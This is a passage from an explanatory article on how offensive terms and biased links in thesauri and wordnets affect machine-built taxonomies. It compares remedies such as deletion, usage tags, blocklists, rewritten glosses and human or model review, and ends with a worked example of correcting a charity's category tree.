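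A closed list also gives no sign that a group is missing. The fourteen labels for people in the CLIP experiment each combined one racial category with either "man" or "woman", so none was accurate for someone of mixed heritage or someone who is neither a man nor a woman. CLIP still gave every face a label. Counting offensive outputs would not reveal the missing groups, and neither would an accuracy score if the test used the same categories as the list.

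Such gaps can be large even in specialist vocabularies. Nesterov and colleagues found no closely matching concept in the Getty thesaurus for 34 of the museum guide's 75 English terms, which surprised them because both come from the heritage sector. The absence of a contentious term matters only if the thesaurus has no better name for the same people, because a cataloguer who must choose from the list then has to use a broader category or a wrong one.

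An entry's description can also change while its label stays the same. Wikidata's entry for "Colored", as a term for Black Americans, had a description that didn't mention that the word is offensive. Nesterov and colleagues note that editors later added this information. The label didn't change, so a taxonomy that had copied only the labels would look up to date. One that had copied the earlier description would still present the word as neutral, and a model reading the entry would find no warning against using it.

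## Repairing the vocabulary and checking the output

No single remedy fixes harmful words, harmful links and harmful uses of a label. Deleting a slur, for example, does not fix a link that places an ordinary word under an insulting parent term. The table compares the main options.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the entry | Slurs and insults that someone has identified | Bad links between ordinary words; older copies of the data | Loses the record of the word |
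| Mark the entry | The same words, if a program reads the tag | Programs that ignore tags | Editors must keep judging words |
| Rewrite the gloss | Stereotypes in definitions and examples | Names and links | Slow work by hand |
| Choose another preferred label | Outdated names for groups | Insults that have no polite equivalent | Groups may disagree about the new name |
| Block listed words | Known spellings | New insults and bad links | Blocks harmless meanings and names of groups |
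| Let the model abstain | Terms without a good parent | Mistakes the model makes confidently | Somebody must place the leftover terms |
| Review labels and links | Anything the reviewers recognise | Anything they overlook | Time |

### Deleting an offensive word or marking it

Deletion protects people who use a word or category without checking what it means. The person who wanted two racial slurs removed from OpenOffice's thesaurus argued that anyone who intends to write an insult doesn't need a thesaurus to suggest one. Deletion also works when a program copies the names in a database and ignores the usage tags.

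Other people in the Apache OpenOffice discussion gave examples of users who would lose something if offensive words were removed from the thesaurus. A legal secretary typing a deposition has to quote witnesses exactly. A writer who knows only an outdated name for African Americans can look it up and find the current one, but only if the thesaurus still lists the old name. Historians need old names to search old records, and researchers who build systems to detect abuse need to know which words are abusive.

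Deleting a word by its spelling can remove its harmless meanings along with the offensive ones. The OpenOffice developer deleted some words but edited others by hand, for example keeping "spade" only as a digging tool. The Open English Wordnet's project page on GitHub has a label for requests to remove a synset and deprecate it in the index that links wordnets. Removing a synset this way could leave words in other languages linked to a deprecated index entry.

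Much of this disagreement goes away if the source database and the taxonomies made from it follow different rules. WordNet can record slurs, with tags, but developers can safely leave them out of a taxonomy for sorting customers or photographs, which doesn't need them.

If an entry stays, its editors have to decide where to put the warning. Pullum would put it only in the metadata. In Choo and Bond's example, the gloss of an obscene word for the penis would be "a penis", with the tag "vulgar" beside it. Stojnic and Lepore (2026) offer some support for this. They deny that contempt is part of a slur's meaning, and point out that theorists who disagree rarely say what any particular slur means.

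Pullum's approach would move warnings from the gloss to metadata tags. Many programs that build taxonomies give the model the gloss but not the tags, so the warnings would no longer reach the model. Developers can avoid this by copying the tags into the prompt.

Commercial dictionaries use more than one label. Oxford Languages has labels including "dated", "derogatory", "offensive" and "vulgar slang", so a customer can keep old-fashioned words and filter out slurs. Its lexicographers review words by subject, and their current projects cover mental health and intellectual disability, politics, sex and gender, and race and ethnicity. A review can change definitions, example sentences, synonyms and etymologies as well as labels, and customers get the changes in regular updates. Princeton has stopped developing WordNet, so its users get no such updates.

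A Slovene thesaurus had no usage labels because a program had compiled it. *Sovražno in grobo besedišče v odzivnem Slovarju sopomenk sodobne slovenščine* (Arhar Holdt, Gantar and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to add three: hateful, coarse, and expressing a negative attitude. The labels concern a word's likely effect on the listener, not whether it is good Slovene. The thesaurus did not yet separate the meanings of ambiguous words, so a one-word label could have misled readers. The team therefore planned a warning icon for version 2.0 that readers could click for a longer explanation. This is a good solution for readers, but a taxonomy program would still need a machine-readable tag.

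Europeana's *DE BIAS Vocabulary EN* also relies on explanation. It suggests alternatives for some terms in museum and archive records, but cautions that replacing offensive language "is not always feasible or advisable". For instance, a title chosen by an artist or photographer is part of the historical record. Changing the preferred label for a category is usually easier, as long as the group has an accepted name and people can still search by the old one.

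A 2025 proposal would add relations to WordNet that link an offensive name for a group to the one the group uses for itself, so that programs can find the accepted name. It would also record how severe a slur is and which group, if any, has reclaimed it. By its estimate, adding a specialised word list could raise WordNet's coverage of slurs from 10–25% to 70–80%. The figures don't come from a count, so they are not evidence that the method works.

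### How much the Taboo Wordnet catches

Choo and Bond built the Taboo Wordnet by adding tags to existing synsets. They matched 397 words from their Japanese list to synsets automatically and another 421 by hand. Because wordnets share synsets, a tag based on a Japanese insult also applies to the English words with that meaning. Choo and Bond then tagged the hyponyms of "criminal", "unpleasant person" and "bad person" as disparaging, and added 38 synsets from a list of English swear words.

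Of the 912 marked synsets, 645 have a tag for offensive language. The other 267 belong only to topics that may be inappropriate in some settings: sex, excrement and LGBTQ+ subjects.

To test the result, they compared the English words in these synsets and in two versions of Hurtlex with the 1,282 offensive words on Wordnik's list. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| List | Words | Also on Wordnik's list | Share of Wordnik's list found | Share of the list's own words that match |
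| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WordNet's original tags | 50 | 18 | 1.4% | 36% |
| Taboo Wordnet, offensive tags only | 1,512 | 82 | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Taboo Wordnet, with topics | 2,095 | 163 | 12.7% | 7.8% |
| Hurtlex, conservative | 2,228 | 98 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Hurtlex, inclusive | 5,965 | 139 | 10.8% | 2.3% |

A filter based on WordNet's original tags would miss 1,264 of the 1,282 words on Wordnik's list. The full Taboo Wordnet finds nine times as many of these words as the original tags do, but still misses 87% of the list. It also finds more of them than the longer version of Hurtlex, though it contains about a third as many words.

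The last column does not measure accuracy, because a word missing from Wordnik's list may still be offensive, and some mismatches are only differences in form, such as a plural on one list and a singular on the other. Converting everything to the singular raised the Taboo Wordnet's matches from 163 to 172. Choo and Bond estimate that about 80% of the missing entries could go into existing synsets, so most of what is missing is slang for concepts that WordNet already has.

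The results also depend on what Wordnik's list contains. Adding the three topics brought in 583 more words, of which 81 (14%) matched, compared with 5% for the offensive tags. The list probably has a lot of sexual vocabulary, which would make it a poor test of how well a resource covers ethnic slurs. The Taboo Wordnet tags only 14 synsets as ethnic slurs, compared with 12 entries in the original, while disparagement tags rose from 40 to 630. Some ethnic insults have the disparagement tag instead, but anyone mainly worried about slurs would gain less from the new tags than they might expect from the total of 912.

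Another weakness of the rule about criminals is that it assumes the links are right. If a program wrongly put "rough sleeper" under "criminal", the rule would tag "rough sleeper" as an insult, and an editor might remove an ordinary term instead of correcting the link. It is safer to check the links before applying the rule. The bond-lab data file has a column for the evidence behind each tag, such as the categories in the Japanese list, so users can look for tags with weak evidence.

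### Blocklists and changing words

A blocklist stops a program from producing certain words, and how well it works depends heavily on who compiled it. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) combined nine lists of offensive words, including Hurtlex, the Taboo Wordnet and Wordnik's list. The nine lists have 30,062 entries but only 21,263 different words. At most 8,799 words can therefore be on more than one list, so at least 58.6% are on only one. A developer who relies on any single list will miss many words that other compilers considered offensive.

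Blocklists also produce false alarms. Franzese and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Thomas Davidson and others in which keyword matching on social media posts confused hate speech with merely offensive language, with a false-positive rate as high as 76%. In a taxonomy, a false alarm would remove a category that somebody needs.

Blocklists are especially likely to remove names for minorities. The Taboo Wordnet includes "gay" and "lesbian" under its LGBTQ+ topic because researchers who study abuse may want to find them, though Choo and Bond don't tag either word as offensive. A developer who blocked all 912 synsets would remove both words from a taxonomy of people. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of result "erasing social groups" and lists it as a harm alongside stereotyping and demeaning them. A model that can no longer use the right label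 may also assign a worse one.

Even a good blocklist goes out of date as words gain new meanings. "Snowflake" once meant only a crystal of snow or a kind of flower, but people now also use it as an insult for someone they consider too easily offended. Blocking the word would remove it from a taxonomy of weather, while allowing it would let the insult through. Princeton's WordNet lists a word's meanings separately, but it can't include an insulting meaning that arose after its editors stopped work.

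Franzese and colleagues collected words like this, which have kept a harmless meaning while gaining an insulting one. They started with the nine lists and took definitions from Wiktionary, a dictionary that volunteers edit. They kept words that appeared both in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. Language models then narrowed down the candidates, and people checked the few that remained. The final lexicon has 19 words with 117 meanings, 44 of them derogatory.

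All 19 words in HALTT changed from harmless to insulting. The researchers attribute this to their newspaper sources, which rarely printed slurs, so a word that had become less offensive would have been hard to spot. HALTT can therefore help editors identify words that need a new warning, but not reclaimed words that no longer need one. Because it has only 19 words, it is more useful for testing a filter than as a filter.

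### Rewriting entries in the Open English Wordnet

Tags and blocklists leave definitions and links unchanged. The Open English Wordnet's developers have changed both, mainly to reduce gender bias. The 2023 edition introduced a clearer method for masculine and feminine forms. The developers also removed "woman" as a synonym of "cleaning woman", according to the change log on ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of english-wordnet*. Before that, a program could have learned that "woman" was another word for a cleaner.

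For the 2024 edition, McCrae and colleagues added 317 synsets and changed the definitions or links of more than 400 others. "Actress", for example, had only "actor" as a hypernym and now also has "woman". When a word applied to one sex only, they searched dictionaries and a large collection of texts for evidence of an equivalent for the other. They added "trophy husband", but found no established female form of "hodman", a labourer who carries bricks.

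McCrae and colleagues chose not to invent male versions of some insulting terms for women, because this would have extended the prejudice to men. The change log instead lists the removal of "disagreeable woman" and "slovenly woman". They also write that their changes removed no synsets, which seems to conflict with the log. The developers may have deleted the phrases but kept the synsets, which can contain other words.

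The developers considered several replacements for "he" in definitions of roles that anyone can have. "He or she" still puts the man first and leaves out people who use neither pronoun. Alternating between the two would be fair overall, but someone who looked up a single definition wouldn't know that. The developers chose "they" in most cases and rewrote a few definitions to avoid pronouns.

The hierarchy now records the sex of 1,186 role words, up from 248 in Princeton WordNet. The average definition of a woman's role grew from 8.1 words to 8.7, while the average for men's roles stayed at about 9.5. Some of that growth may come from the new synsets, since the 2024 average covers nearly twice as many women's roles. McCrae and colleagues acknowledge that they treated gender as binary. They also didn't test whether a model trained on the new edition makes fewer biased links.

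The 2024 revision seems to be the latest large repair of this kind, since the 2025 edition mainly moved proper nouns. Open English Wordnet still publishes each edition in Princeton's old file format, so developers can switch older programs to it fairly easily.

### Review by people and by models

Most of these repairs require someone to find the problem first. The Slovene project shows that people can check a large vocabulary. Arhar Holdt and colleagues had 65,615 groups of synonyms and set aside 24,945 that had subject labels such as "electricity", because they expected to find little offensive language there. Three students independently reviewed each of the remaining groups. The synonyms in a group helped them see which meaning of an ambiguous word was intended. Grouping also saved time, because the students could make a decision as soon as they found one bad word.

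The team counted a group as hateful or coarse if even one student said so. This left 1,810 of 40,672 groups (4.5%) for closer study. Another 31.3% contained words that were negative in some other way, but many of these words, such as "destroy", needed no label. Setting technical terms aside was reasonable for electricity but would be riskier for medicine, where a clinical term can become an insult in everyday use.

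The students made about 122,000 judgements. The 2024 Open English Wordnet has 7,247 synsets for people's roles, so having three people review each one would take about 21,700 judgements, less than a fifth of the Slovene total. The synset count may leave out some names of peoples, but reviewing WordNet's labels for people appears feasible.

Reviewers can't settle these questions just by counting how often people use a word in a certain way. Nimb writes in *Fra ‘sandheden om sproget’ til et opgør med stereotyper* that lexicographers have begun to realise that their usual methods don't work for words about gender, sexuality and ethnicity, because collections of text contain stereotypes. A link that appears often in these texts may reflect a common prejudice.

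Language models are faster than people but can be very inconsistent. For HALTT, Franzese and colleagues gave two versions of Gemini 3 a list of 522 words and asked each to pick out the hateful ones, first as a linguist of the early twentieth century and then as a modern one. A word that a model picked in only one of these roles was a candidate for having changed. The researchers ran each model ten times. The candidates from two runs of the same model overlapped by only about 20% on average, and those from the two models by about 5%.

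The researchers kept the 23 words that both models had proposed at least once, and people then rejected four. The 23 included all five words that the researchers had picked in advance as a check. One of the five was "snowflake", which the historical prompt had given as an example of a harmless word, so the check was easier to pass. Deciding how people saw a word a century ago is also harder than deciding whether it is offensive now. Still, these results are a good reason not to audit a vocabulary with a single run of a model.

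A model may do better with a word list to consult. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) combined two methods of finding hate speech in tweets. The first looked for words from a list of 3,904 English terms and had a model check whether each was offensive in context. The second had a model judge the whole tweet without the list. The table gives the results for English with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that people considered hateful, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that were flagged.

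| Method | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word list, with a model checking the meaning | 94% | 29% |
| Model alone | 93% | 76% |
| Both | 92% | 89% |

The list found hateful tweets that the model had missed, with almost no loss of precision. With a much smaller model, though, adding the list did not improve the overall English score. The test covered only tweets, so it did not measure how well either method would find an insulting link in a taxonomy.

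### When the model should abstain

Some cases are unclear even to people. Three annotators judged each tweet in that test, and they could answer "Unsure". On the English tweets where all three gave the same definite answer, the combined method had a precision of 97%. When Liartis and colleagues added the disputed and uncertain tweets and treated them as harmless, precision fell to 47%. So about half of the tweets the system flagged were ones on which the annotators disagreed or were unsure. The system could only flag a tweet or pass it, so it could not separate these from the clear cases.

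A taxonomy program can abstain by leaving a term unplaced until somebody has looked at it. If p is the chance that a proposed link is harmful, H the cost of publishing a harmful link and R the cost of a review, it is worth asking a person when

p × H > R

If one harmful link counts as much as 100 reviews, the program should abstain whenever p, the probability that a link is harmful, is above 1%. H, the harm such a link would do, is low for a term such as "Arctic Ocean", so the program can accept a higher p there than for the name of an ethnic group.

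Estimating p is difficult. A model that associates a group with crime may be confident in a prejudiced link, and models often choose a definite answer even when they have a neutral option. A simpler rule is to have a person review every new term that names a kind of person, however confident the model is. This takes more work, but most taxonomies outside fields such as medicine and social services probably contain few such terms.

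Abstaining can be unfair if the program does it more often for some groups than for others. A group is missing from the taxonomy while its terms are waiting for review. Developers should therefore count unplaced terms by group and set a time limit for reviewing them.

### A worked review

Suppose a housing charity sorts the letters it receives by the kind of person who wrote them. It took most of its categories from an old database, and a language model added "rough sleeper". None of the labels has a usage tag.

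```
person
├── worker
│   ├── policeman
│   │   └── policewoman
│   └── seasonal worker
├── traveller
│   ├── tourist
│   └── Gypsy
├── offender
│   ├── thief
│   └── rough sleeper     (added by the model)
└── unwelcome person
    └── sneak
```

Two reviewers, working separately, start by reading each label and its gloss, then compare notes. A filter that relied on tags would have accepted all 13 categories. The reviewers delete "unwelcome person" and "sneak", which are insults that the charity has no reason to use. The letters under "thief" come from people who are only accused of theft, so the reviewers rename the category "person accused of theft". The letters under "Gypsy" are all from Roma families, so they change the label to "Roma" and keep the old name only as a search term. If the letters had come from several peoples, the reviewers would have had to split the category.

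Next, they check the ten remaining links by reading each one as a sentence, such as "Every tourist is a traveller", and asking whether it is true by definition. Four links fail:

- A policewoman is not a kind of policeman. The charity doesn't need to know an officer's sex, so "police officer" replaces both labels.
- Roma people are not travellers by definition, and the link repeats a stereotype. The reviewers move "Roma" directly under "person".
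- A person accused of theft may be innocent, so this category also moves under "person".
- Sleeping rough doesn't make somebody an offender. The reviewers move "rough sleeper" under "person" too, and delete "offender", which is now empty.

A blocklist would not have caught the placement of "rough sleeper" under "offender", because both are ordinary terms. A rule that tagged everything under "offender" as disparaging would have flagged the term "rough sleeper" rather than its placement.

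To find gaps, the reviewers try to file 100 recent letters in the corrected taxonomy. Suppose 40 fit only under "person", and most of these are from tenants or people who care for a relative. The reviewers add "tenant" and "carer". They also notice that the Roma are the only ethnic group with a category. A Roma tenant who writes about a rent increase could be filed by ethnicity, while other tenants would be filed by their problem, so the reviewers remove "Roma". If the charity needs to track discrimination, it can let people state their ethnicity in a separate, optional field.

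```
person
├── worker
│   ├── police officer
│   └── seasonal worker
├── traveller
│   └── tourist
├── person accused of theft
├── rough sleeper
├── tenant
└── carer
```

The reviewers still need to check how the model uses the new categories. They can give it pairs of terms that differ only in the group they name, such as "Dutch tenant" and "Roma tenant", and repeat the test several times because one run may not be typical. If the model puts the first under "tenant" and the second under "traveller", the reviewers should correct the placement and recheck every other link it has proposed for terms that describe people.
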